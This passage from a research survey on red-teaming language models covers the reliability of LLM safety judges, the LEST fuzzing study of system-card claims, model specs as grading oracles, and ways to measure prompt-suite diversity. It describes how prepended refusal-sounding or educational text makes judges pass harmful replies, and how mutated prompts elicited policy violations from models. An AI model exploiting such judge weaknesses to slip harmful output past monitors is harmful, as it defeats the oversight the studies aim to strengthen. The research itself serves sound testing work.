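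These replies are harder to judge than average because the sample leaves out every plain refusal that the first judge recognised. The same judges would score much better on all of a model's replies. But red-teamers count failures by counting flagged replies, so this sample is the right one for that purpose.

Asking several judges didn't solve the problem. For some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with people. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining one was right at most 30% of the time.

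False alarms also favour methods that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a method that makes 1,000 attempts at a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success, even if the model never complies. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. That method can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. A generator guided by a judge's scores, such as STELLAR, runs a related risk because it may learn to search where the judge is wrong.

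Style alone can change a judge's verdict. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a fixed piece of text before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, trying nine such additions on eight judges. The replies stayed the same, so a judge that changed its verdict had almost certainly made an error.

An opening that sounded like a refusal made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". When it graded identical text repeatedly, its verdicts varied on only 0.5% of replies. The same opening changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Llama Guard 4, a moderation model, was less affected by that opening than GPT-4o-mini but accepted 12.3% of harmful replies after an educational-sounding introduction. The verdicts of another moderation model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, hardly changed in any of the tests.

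Taking the majority of three verdicts barely helped GPT-4o-mini, and the share of verdicts it changed fell only to 18.2%. That share was 1.7% when the researchers used a different grading prompt, which told the model to ignore tone and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content. Most of the judges were small or mid-priced models and the replies came from old models, so the exact rates may not carry over to the best current judges. The new prompt is easy to try with any of them.

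The reliability of LLM judges also varies by subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found them more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Advice about medicines is closer to the second group, because a reply that recommends one tablet too many may still be polite, well organised and full of sensible warnings.

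### Ask people

A pharmacist who reads the replies can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule about. For example, the carer might mention that her mother takes a blood thinner, and the assistant might give the correct labelled dose of ibuprofen without pointing out the danger. The log would look fine, the answers to related prompts would agree, and a judge given only the label could easily accept the reply.

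People disagree too, and how much depends on the question. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) measured a multi-rater kappa of 0.63 on whether an answer was complete, but only 0.12 to 0.27 on whether it was relevant, clearly structured and within scope. If reviewers agree that little, a single reviewer's verdict is weak evidence of a failure. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats all oracles as "heuristic devices", useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision.

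Time also limits human review. At two minutes a reply, one person needs almost 11 hours for the 324 medicine questions, and three people who each read every reply need more than 32 hours in total. Researchers therefore often let automatic judges flag possible failures and have people check only those. The human check removes false alarms but can't recover failures that the judges missed.

### LEST: from documented claims to confirmed failures

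Moshood and colleagues used this two-stage approach in October 2026. Their method, LEST, takes its behaviour specification from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how a model behaved in safety tests. They used the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and looked at three topics: mental health and self-harm, violent content, and fairness.

A program extracted 178 candidate statements, and three researchers decided that 56 of them were claims about the model. They then asked which claims an outsider could test by sending prompts. Of the 27 that failed this check, 18 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders can't observe or repeat. Six concerned one component in isolation, such as a safety filter, and no prompt could objectively settle the other three.

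The researchers chose 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, an existing collection of requests that models are supposed to refuse, and matched them to claims by hand. They matched a prompt to a claim only if the model's reply would be evidence about that claim, not just because the two shared a topic.

| Claims in the two system cards | Number |
|---|---|
| All safety claims | 56 |
| Testable by prompting | 29 |
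| Testable, with at least one matching benchmark prompt | 17 |
| Testable by whether the model refuses | 11 |
| Testable by refusal, with a matching prompt | 9 |
| Contradicted by at least one confirmed failure | 6 |

The benchmark had prompts on all three topics but left 12 of the 29 testable claims untested. Refusal was a suitable oracle for only 11 claims. For example, one card includes the claim that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a model that complies with one confirms the claim.

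LEST then altered the prompts. It picked one at random from a pool, applied one of seven kinds of edit and returned the result to the pool if it passed automatic checks, so a prompt could accumulate several edits. After five 20-minute runs, the researchers selected 1,836 edited prompts.

LEST uses mutation-based fuzzing. It has no feature model and doesn't generate prompts from a description of valid inputs, so it can't guarantee which combinations its suite contains. By the last stages of selection, ten of the 97 original prompts had no edited version left. The "specification" in the paper's title refers to behaviour. LEST therefore provides evidence about oracles, but doesn't show whether model-based fuzzing produces more diverse prompts.

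The models gave 3,417 replies to edited versions of requests they had originally refused. Three classifiers labelled each reply, and a majority labelled 312 of them as compliant. Three researchers then checked these 312 replies in two steps.

The researchers first asked whether the edited prompt was still harmful in the same way as the original. In 159 cases it wasn't, and in another 18 they reached no majority. That left 135 cases in which the prompt had kept its intent or might have. They then read the replies in those cases and found that 94 didn't really comply, 19 did, and 22 were unclear or divided them. The 19 confirmed failures made up 6.1% of the flags, and in all of them the prompt had clearly kept its harmful intent.

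Repeating the prompts would not have exposed the false alarms. When the researchers sent each of the 312 prompts four more times, the classifiers again labelled about 80% of the replies as compliant. A stable result can mean that the model keeps failing or that the classifiers keep making the same mistake.

The figure of 19 is uncertain, even without counting any failures the classifiers missed, because the researchers agreed only moderately with each other. Their kappa was 0.557 when they validated the flagged cases and 0.457 when they decided which claims refusal could test.

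The number of contradicted claims, six, is a poor measure of how varied the failures were. Four of the six concern Claude and mental health, where the researchers confirmed one failure, so a single prompt contradicted all four. Claude's six confirmed failures on violent content contradicted no claims, because the prompts behind them didn't match either of the two claims that could be tested by whether Claude refused. The number of contradicted claims depends heavily on how the developer divided up its documentation.

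### When judging errors look like variety

False alarms can change which kinds of failure a suite appears to find, as well as how many. The LEST results by topic show this.

| Topic | Flagged by classifiers | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 209 (67%) | 5 (26%) |
| Mental health and self-harm | 60 (19%) | 1 (5%) |
| Violent content | 43 (14%) | 13 (68%) |

Violent content had the fewest flags but accounted for two-thirds of the confirmed failures. A developer who saw only the flags would conclude that two-thirds of the failures concerned fairness. Looser filtering may partly explain why fairness had so many flags. LEST didn't check that the meaning stayed similar when an edit replaced one social group with another, and it didn't apply its final filter for harmless prompts to the fairness topic.

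The flags also make the failures look more varied than they are. If each combination of model, topic and kind of edit counts as a separate type of failure, the classifiers flagged 29 types and people confirmed ten. All seven kinds of edit led to flagged failures, but only five led to confirmed ones.

A more varied suite could be especially likely to make a judge's errors look like separate faults. If the medicine assistant had no faults and a judge wrongly flagged 3% of its replies, a suite of 324 questions would produce about ten false alarms. If every question had its own wording, the replies would differ too, and the judge might flag a story in one, a blunt tone in another and an unfamiliar brand name in a third. The tester would see what looked like ten different faults. If all 324 questions followed one sentence pattern, the replies would be more alike, and the judge would be more likely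 to repeat one mistake that the tester could recognise.

Missed failures, by contrast, can make a suite look less diverse than it is, because a judge can overlook a whole category. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the opening that sounded like a refusal led GPT-4o-mini to accept 46% of the harmful replies about disinformation that it had previously caught, but none of the 17 about malware and hacking. A suite that found both kinds of failure could therefore appear to have found only one.

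A tester who wants to count kinds of failure doesn't have to review every flag. They can sort the flagged replies into groups, read each group until they confirm one failure, and count only the groups that have one. This is quick for groups with many real failures, but in the fairness results above, where about one flag in 42 was real, it could mean reading most of the flagged replies. Whether the groups make sense is a separate problem, part of measuring diversity.

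### Can a published specification serve as the oracle?

Some developers now publish long documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". If these documents are precise enough, a red-teamer could take the behaviour specification from them instead of inventing one.

The best evidence that failure can be judged against written clauses comes from OpenAI's own tests. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) divided the Model Spec into 225 testable clauses and wrote 596 prompts for them with help from language models. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The clauses are therefore specific enough to separate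 better models from worse ones, at least on the everyday requests in this set, which contains no adversarial prompts.

However, the grader had both the Model Spec and a short rubric for each prompt stating what compliance meant in that case. In one prompt, the developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so the rubric accepts only a single haiku. Guo and Wolfe consider the Model Spec sufficient in theory, but they found that rubrics made the grading more accurate. They also tested the rubrics on sample replies that people had labelled.

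Without case-by-case guidance, judges can follow the wording of a clause and miss its purpose. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under one OpenAI statement, the assistant should help prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the replies as violations. Ahmed and colleagues blame the statement's wording, since CPR would have prevented the harm. The medicine assistant could have the same problem if its rule forbade "medical advice" and a parent asked what to do about an overdose.

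Judges can also read the same clause differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Three leading models judged whether the replies followed OpenAI's specification. Each pair agreed about 70% of the time, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the principles.

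The specification itself was part of the problem. All five OpenAI models broke it on 9.7% of the requests where they differed most from one another, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. In the high-disagreement cases, Zhang and colleagues found principles that contradicted each other, so no reply could satisfy both. Ordinary requests would cause fewer conflicts than these deliberately difficult ones, but red-teamers also look for difficult cases.

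Some studies with narrower rules report much higher agreement. Jindal and colleagues gave a judge a written policy for each type of harm, such as violence or misinformation, and its verdicts matched those of three in-house safety experts with a kappa above 0.8. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports 0.86 between a model and expert reviewers over more than 24,000 judgements, using specifications written for each scenario. These studies differ from Zhang and colleagues' study in too many ways to compare them directly, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that narrow rules leave less to interpret.

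Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, similarly says that compliance with a rule never to generate a certain kind of content is easier to assess than compliance with an instruction to balance two principles. He also warns that developers who have to show that their models comply may make difficult clauses vaguer or leave them out.

On this evidence, published specifications are a good source of things to test, but most of their clauses need more detail before anyone can use them to decide whether a reply is a failure. A feature model can supply some of that detail. If the labels give one dose for all adults and another for children, the 324 medicine questions need only 24 rubrics: 15 for adults (five medicines × three types of request) and nine for children (three medicines × the same three types). The framing doesn't change the right answer, so the generator can attach the correct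 rubric to every question it writes. Prompts from an unguided language model aren't labelled with their features, so someone would have to read each one to find out which rubric applies.

The rubrics would be enough to judge whether the assistant gave the right dose or time, but not whether it should also have told the carer to call a doctor. They would also be wrong for any prompt whose text didn't match its planned features.

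## How should the diversity of a prompt suite be measured?

A fair comparison needs separate measures of input diversity, coverage and failure diversity, because a suite can score high on one and low on another. The table lists seven measures that researchers use or have proposed.

| Measure | Calculated from | More diverse when |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | words and phrases that prompts share | lower |
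| Mean embedding distance | average difference in meaning between two prompts | higher |
| Vendi score | similarities between all pairs of prompts | higher |
| Cluster entropy | how evenly the prompts fill a set of topic groups | higher |
| Feature-model coverage | feature labels on each prompt | higher |
| Activation coverage | the tested model's internal activity as it reads the prompts | higher |
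| Distinct failures | confirmed failures, sorted into kinds | higher |

### Count shared words

BLEU scores how many of a text's words and short phrases also appear in one or more reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each prompt in turn, uses the rest of the suite as references, and averages the results:

Self-BLEU(*V*) = (1/|*V*|) · Σ BLEU(*t*, *V* without *t*), over every prompt *t* in the suite *V*.

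Self-BLEU compares every prompt with every other, so doubling the suite roughly quadruples the computation. According to *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), this makes it impractical for large collections.

Word overlap can be a poor guide to what a prompt tests. "How soon can she take her next dose of ibuprofen?" shares nine of its ten words with the same question about aspirin. The two also share eight of nine two-word phrases, seven of eight three-word phrases and six of seven four-word phrases. Their BLEU score, the geometric mean of these four proportions, is about 0.88, so the questions look almost redundant even though they concern different medicines. "When's Mum all right to have more Nurofen?" asks the same thing as the ibuprofen question, because Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen, but the two have no words in common, so their BLEU score is 0.

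The medicine assistant's two faults depend on features, not wording, so self-BLEU ranks the suites in the wrong order for this assistant. It is still a quick way to spot a suite that came from a single template, and it is more relevant if a tester suspects that failures depend on phrasing.

### Measure distance in meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Mean embedding distance averages the difference over all pairs of prompts:

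*D* = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] · Σ [1 − cos(φ(*x*ᵢ), φ(*x*ⱼ))], over all pairs *i* < *j*,

where *n* is the number of prompts and φ(*x*) is the embedding of prompt *x*. A good embedding model should place the ibuprofen and Nurofen questions close together.

Embedding distance reflects everything in the text, including details irrelevant to the test. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that prompts with very different embeddings don't necessarily use different attack styles or concern different risk categories. An average distance also hides how the prompts are arranged, a problem the Vendi score was partly meant to solve.

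### Work out the effective number of prompts

The Vendi score estimates how many completely different prompts a suite is worth. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. The tester first chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical prompts and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities between all *n* prompts form a table, or matrix, *K*. The score is

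VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*. These are *n* numbers, none of them negative, that add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each one gives the share of the suite that lies along one independent direction of variation.

For example, a suite might have four prompts that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs.

| | A | A again | B | B again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
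| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A again** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B again** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by 4 turns every 1 into 1/4. Each pair then has eigenvalues of 1/2 and 0, so the full list is 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so it is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2. The four prompts therefore count as exp(ln 2) = 2 prompts.

If the prompts in each pair were close paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues would be 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025, and the score would be 2.44. Paraphrasing therefore raises the score a little, but much less than a new question would.

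The score also stays informative as suites become more varied. Suppose a large suite consists of equal-sized groups of identical prompts, and the groups are unrelated.

| Number of groups | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 20 |

Going from 10 groups to 20 doubles the Vendi score but barely changes the mean distance.

Mean distance can also miss differences in how features combine. Suppose questions vary in speaker (parent or carer) and framing (plain or mentioning severe pain), and the similarity of two questions is the fraction of these factors on which they match. One suite has the plain question from a parent twice and the severe-pain question from a carer twice. Another has each of the four combinations once. The mean distance is 2/3 for both suites, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second.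 In the first suite, a tester couldn't tell whether a failure was due to the speaker or the framing.

Uneven suites score lower. If 90 of 100 prompts are copies of one question and ten are copies of an unrelated one, the score is 1.38. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores whose order, *q*, sets how much rare items count:

VS*q* = (Σ λᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*)).

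The original score is the limit as *q* approaches 1. For the 90 and 10 copies, order 2 gives 1.22 and order 0 gives 2. A red-teamer looking for rare problems might prefer a low order, but order 0 counts every tiny difference in full, so it would score the two pairs of close paraphrases as 4.

The Vendi score doesn't measure the quality of prompts. A hundred unrelated pieces of nonsense would score close to 100, so Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting a measure of quality alongside it. The score also depends on the similarity function. This is useful if the tester knows which differences matter, but scores from different papers are rarely comparable as a result.

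### Which embedding measures work best?

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures against three things that people may mean by diversity: variety (the number of topics), balance (how evenly the texts are divided among them) and disparity (how different the topics are). For each of the three, they built five collections of 10,000 items, with a known order from least to most diverse, and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a reversed one −1.

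Mean distance, the most common measure, did well on simulated data but scored about half as much on sentences from Wikipedia. Graph Entropy, which first links the texts in a network, had the highest average score there, 0.88. Chamfer distance, the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, scored 0.82, and the Vendi score 0.77. No measure responded to only one of the three components, so a higher score doesn't show whether a suite covers new topics or just balances the old ones better.

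The results also depended on the embedding model. With one model, mean distance was weak on both variety and balance; with another, it was strong on balance but still weak on variety. An embedding model trained to recognise writing style couldn't capture differences in topic at all. A tester who wants prompts that vary in both tone and topic may therefore need two embedding models and two scores.

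Su and colleagues advise against mean distance. If the tester has no particular component of diversity in mind, they recommend Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi score. The Vendi score is useful for red-teaming because a result of 20 can be interpreted without comparing it to other scores. Their ranking may not hold exactly for a few hundred questions about medicines, which are very different from the 10,000 Wikipedia sentences on up to 50 topics that they used.

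### Sort the prompts into topics

Another approach sorts the prompts into *k* groups by similarity and calculates how evenly they fill the groups:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), over all groups *c*,

where *p*(*c*) is the share of prompts in group *c*. The maximum is ln *k*, when every group has the same number of prompts.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) report this measure for *HumanAgencyBench*, which tests whether AI assistants support people's ability to direct their own lives. The benchmark has 500 prompts for each of six behaviours, all written by GPT-4.1. The similarity figures compare the words in two prompts, with more weight on unusual words. The entropy is calculated over 20 groups, so its maximum is ln 20, or 3.00.

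| Behaviour | Mean similarity | 95th percentile of similarity | Cluster entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | 0.020 | 0.076 | 2.94 |
| Avoid value manipulation | 0.030 | 0.082 | 2.94 |
| Correct misinformation | 0.022 | 0.062 | 2.88 |
| Defer important decisions | 0.048 | 0.093 | 2.93 |
| Encourage learning | 0.026 | 0.072 | 2.88 |
| Maintain social boundaries | 0.040 | 0.107 | 2.92 |

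An entropy of 2.88 corresponds to about 18 groups of equal size, and 2.94 to about 19. It is good practice to report the 95th percentile of pairwise similarity as well as the mean, because some pairs can be very similar even when the average is low. Here even the more similar pairs share few distinctive words.

The table is weaker evidence of varied meaning. Two prompts can have the same meaning but different wording, and *k*-means grouping would produce 20 groups even if all 500 prompts were paraphrases of one question. Sturgeon and colleagues give no figures for another suite, so it is hard to judge whether a mean similarity of 0.020 is unusually low.

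The researchers' selection method also favours an even spread. GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate prompts for each behaviour, with a randomly chosen social context in each request. The researchers kept the 2,000 that scored best for quality, sorted them into clusters and took the most central prompt from each. The table therefore covers only prompts already selected for variety, so it can't show how repetitive the original 3,000 were.

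### Label the features

Coverage of a feature model, which earlier sections used to compare test suites, has a simple formula:

*C*(*t*) = (permitted combinations of *t* values that appear in the suite) / (all permitted combinations of *t* values).

Pair coverage for the medicine model is the number of different pairs that appear in the suite, divided by 117. Coverage is easier to act on than a Vendi score, because the tester can see which pairs are missing and write prompts that contain them. Repeating a pair doesn't raise coverage, since each pair counts once however many prompts contain it.

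Calculating it for a hand-built suite takes more work, because somebody has to read each prompt and label its features. Somebody should also read and label generated prompts, because their text may not match the planned features. Some prompts won't fit the feature model, and the tester should count those separately instead of forcing them into the nearest category.

### Look inside the model

In place of code coverage, some researchers measure which of a language model's artificial neurons respond to a suite. In its simplest form, neuron coverage is

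NC = (neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one prompt) / (all neurons).

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of neuron coverage on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2. One experiment compared 5,000 real texts with sets made by repeatedly making slight changes to a small number of texts. On classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, setting and model.

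A second experiment compared texts from one category with texts from two. A set of 5,000 texts from two categories should score higher than 5,000 from one, which should score higher than 2,500 from one. Coverage gave this order in 30 of 33 cases. However, the researchers had trained the models to distinguish these categories, such as positive and negative reviews, so one would expect the categories to produce different activity inside the models.

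Neuron coverage was much worse at identifying tests that expose errors. Adding altered texts that the model misclassified raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding altered texts that it still classified correctly. Almost all the gain came from adding new inputs, whether or not the model misclassified them.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to limit the measurement to activity related to harmful requests. They recorded a model's internal state as it read 100 harmful prompts and found the 64 directions in which that state varied most. For a new prompt *x*, the activation along direction *j* is

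*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − μ),

where *h*(*x*) is the internal state, μ is its average over the 100 prompts and *v*ⱼ is the direction. Three of their six measures look at directions one at a time. The simplest is the share of the 64 that at least one prompt activates strongly. The other three look at combinations, such as the share of the 2,016 pairs of directions that are active together in some prompt.

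They then built suites of 100 prompts from two, five or ten categories of harm and tested them on three open models with about seven billion parameters each. The table shows the average change in coverage relative to the two-category suites.

| Measure | Five categories | Ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| RACC, single directions | +14% | +33% |
| RACC, combinations | +28% | +72% |
| Neuron coverage | −4% | +1% |

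In Wei and colleagues' tests, RACC tracked category diversity, but ordinary neuron coverage did not. This differs from Ren and colleagues' result, probably because Wei and colleagues used small suites and general chat models not trained to sort prompts into these categories.

However, RACC depends on the 100 prompts that define its directions. In another experiment, every suite covered two categories of harm, but the suites differed in whether those categories matched the 100 prompts. The combination score was 34% lower for suites with no matching category. Like a feature model, RACC only measures coverage of what the tester chose to include.

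A high score doesn't always indicate a useful test either. On one model, the prompt that increased the coverage of pairs the most was an apparently innocent question about how the model protects user data from hackers. On another, ordinary prompts had already activated every pair, so new prompts couldn't raise the score.

### Does activation coverage help find failures?

Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a mutation-based fuzzer. It altered 1,000 starting texts to produce 10,000 new ones, and kept those that increased coverage so it could alter them again. Random alteration produced 1,589 texts that the model misclassified. Using a single coverage measure as a guide produced between 1,604 and 1,815, and using three together produced 2,045, 29% more than random alteration.

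Some of this gain may have come from keeping altered texts and altering them again, so that changes built up. The random method worked from the original texts. Also, the failures were wrong classifications rather than unsafe replies, and Ren and colleagues didn't report how many kinds of failure they found.

Wei and colleagues used coverage to choose prompts from a fixed pool instead of generating new ones. In a pool where 70% of the attacks had failed, they ranked batches by how much coverage each would add. Ranking by the RACC measures put an average of 110 to 115 successful attacks in the first half, compared with 89 for neuron coverage. The first half also included 37 or 38 categories of harm with RACC, compared with 33 with neuron coverage.

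In a second pool, half the prompts were paraphrases or harmless requests. When the researchers selected half of this pool with RACC's single-direction measures, 75% of the selected prompts were useful. When they used neuron coverage instead, only 25% were useful, which is worse than the 50% expected from random selection.

Activation coverage therefore looks promising for trimming a large suite, but neither study tested whether it can steer a generator towards more kinds of unsafe reply. Measuring it requires access to the model's internal states, which developers of closed models don't give outsiders. Wei and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

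### Count kinds of failure

The most direct measure of what a suite found is the number of different groups among its confirmed failures:

*F* = number of different values of *c*(*x*), over all prompts *x* with a confirmed failure,

where *c*(*x*) is the group that failure belongs to. The groups can come from people, from fixed categories or from a program that clusters the failures by similarity, as Sorokin and colleagues do for STELLAR.

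The count depends on how finely the tester divides the failures. The medicine assistant's 58 failing combinations form two groups by framing, five by medicine, and 18 by speaker and medicine together. A tester should therefore fix the grouping rule before seeing the results and apply it to every suite. Reporting the count at two levels of detail also helps, because a suite that leads at both is less likely to lead only because of how the failures were grouped.

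### How a diversity score can mislead

The most serious problem in comparing generators is circularity. A generator that covers every pair in its own feature model will score 100% on that model by construction. For example, the 30-test array for the medicine assistant covers all 117 pairs. Suppose a pharmacist writes 30 questions and ten fall outside the model, including one about aspirin for a feverish child. The other 20 can contain at most 20 of the 30 pairs of medicine and framing, so the pharmacist's suite can cover at most 107 of the 117 pairs, or about 91%, and its most original questions lower its score. Scoring both suites on the pharmacist's own list of topics would instead put the generator at a disadvantage.

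The same thing happens when a generator selects prompts by embedding distance and the tester scores them with the same embeddings, or when developers train an attacker to maximise the diversity measure they later report. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) labelled every generator's output by the same procedure and compared the generators at equal compute, but the labels came from the taxonomy that guided their own generator. Equal sample sizes and labels from an independent list would make such a comparison more convincing.

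Suite size also skews diversity measures. The same random generator tends to cover more combinations the longer it runs, and the Vendi score and the number of failure groups also tend to grow with the suite. Self-BLEU can instead make a larger suite look less diverse, because each prompt is compared with more references that might contain the same phrases.

Testers can correct for size by comparing random subsets. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) does this for self-BLEU by averaging the score over 100 random subsets of *k* prompts each. For kinds of failure, a formula gives the expected number in a random sample of *k* failures:

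*E*(*k*) = Σ [1 − C(*N* − *N*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)], over all kinds *i*,

where *N* is the total number of failures, *N*ᵢ is the number of kind *i*, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

For example, suppose one suite finds 200 failures of ten kinds, with 155 of one kind and five of each of the others, and a second suite finds 20 failures of six kinds. A random 20 failures from the first suite would contain only 4.7 kinds on average, so the second suite's failures are more varied. But if both suites used 1,000 tests, the first found four more kinds. A tester should report both comparisons, because the one with equal numbers of failures measures how varied the failures are, and the one with equal numbers of tests measures how many kinds each method finds for the same amount of testing.

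Surface edits can also raise a score without adding anything to test. Adding a different remark about the weather to each copy of a question lowers self-BLEU and increases the distance between embeddings. Wei and colleagues observed a similar effect inside the models. On one of their two datasets, adding paraphrases of existing prompts raised neuron coverage by 22%, while adding new harmful prompts raised it by 8%. The RACC measures rose by 7% with the paraphrases and 11% with the new prompts.

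### A fair way to compare suites

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about attack success rates rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements with low validity. Comparisons of diversity can fail for the same reasons, but a tester can avoid most of these problems by setting a few rules in advance.

Each method should get the same number of prompts. To compare a pharmacist, an unguided language model and a feature-based generator on the medicine assistant, a tester could allow each 100 prompts and send all the prompts to the same version of the assistant with the same settings. If a method rewrites prompts after seeing the replies, every attempt should count towards its 100. The tester should also record the working hours and computing each method used, since writing a feature model may take days. Automated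 methods need several runs, because a single run could do well by chance.

The people who label the prompts shouldn't know which method wrote them. The tester can shuffle all 300 together, remove formatting that gives away the source, and ask two people to label each prompt by what it says. Their list of categories should come from an independent source, such as a record of questions to a pharmacy helpline, and include a category for prompts that don't fit the others. The tester should report prompts that make no sense as invalid and exclude them from the diversity scores, because they would otherwise count as variety.

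At least one diversity measure should be independent of every generator in the comparison. A Vendi score would qualify if none of the methods had used the score's embedding model to write or select prompts. Coverage of a generator's own feature model shows whether that generator worked as intended, so the tester can still report it, but not as evidence that the generator's suite is more diverse than the others.

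Confirmed failures belong in a separate table. For each method, the table should give the number of replies that the judge flagged, the number that people confirmed as failures, and the number of kinds of failure among those confirmed, both for the full budget and for samples of equal size. People should also read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, to look for kinds of failure it missed.

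## How diverse are prompts from people, unguided models and trained attackers?

All three sources tend to produce less variety than the number of prompts suggests. People can think of failures that nobody has listed, but the test suites they write have gaps and go out of date. Unguided language models keep generating variations on a few ideas, and attackers trained to succeed repeat whatever works.

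### Hand-built suites

BeaverTails, the collection of malicious questions that one practitioner found repetitive, has 839 entries about drugs. Most concern older substances such as cocaine and methamphetamine. According to *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025), only one mentions fentanyl, which the paper calls the leading cause of drug-related deaths worldwide. A suite with one question about a drug can't show whether a model fails when someone words the question differently or gives another reason for asking.

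That count covers one drug in one dataset, but other suites are uneven too. Ugarte and colleagues cite a review by the SORRY-Bench team, who found many prompts about fraud and hacking but few about crimes against animals. Most datasets also consist of plain questions and commands. SORRY-Bench itself has no matching prompt for 12 of the 29 testable claims in the LEST study.

Published prompts can also stop working. Developers may train new models on them, but a model that has learned to refuse one prompt may still fail on a similar one. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested four hand-built prompt sets, including BeaverTails, on eight large models in *AutoRed*, and no set succeeded more than 7.7% of the time on any model. The experiment can't show whether the models had learned from these prompts or had become better at refusing direct requests. Either way, a set that rarely causes failures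 can't reveal many kinds of failure, however varied its prompts are.

People have a clearer advantage when they are actively testing a system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Microsoft, 2025) points out that benchmarks measure harms people already have in mind, while the company's red team explores unfamiliar situations and helps define new categories of harm. For example, when language models became more persuasive, the team began to consider how someone might use that ability to hurt others. A feature model would not have included this factor until somebody thought of it.

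*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teamers, also found that their work goes beyond lists of known harms. They draw on what they know about a system's defences and its users, including malicious and vulnerable people. When the teams defending a system see such a list in advance, they often strengthen the system against the listed risks, so the red team finds less by testing them.

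This evidence consists of red-teamers' accounts of their work, which show that people can find failures outside existing categories, but not how often they do so or whether a model would have found the same ones. The range of failures people find also depends on what they are asked to look for. Feffer and colleagues conclude from their review that red-teaming instructions implicitly limit which harms red-teamers can find.

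Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) note in *CART* that a fixed suite's results don't influence what gets tested next, so it loses part of the human advantage. If the medicine assistant gave a strange answer about aspirin, a pharmacist could ask five more questions about it, while a fixed suite would run its next prompt.

### Unguided models

Recent measurements largely support Zeller's expectation that language models favour common outputs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

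Changing the model made little difference. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, and two models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. A sampling method intended to increase variety still left 61% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8.

But two answers can have a similarity of 0.8 without expressing the same idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sorted answers to the same request by their main idea. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, probably because they shared a topic, length and style. Depending on the sorting method, 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition was real.

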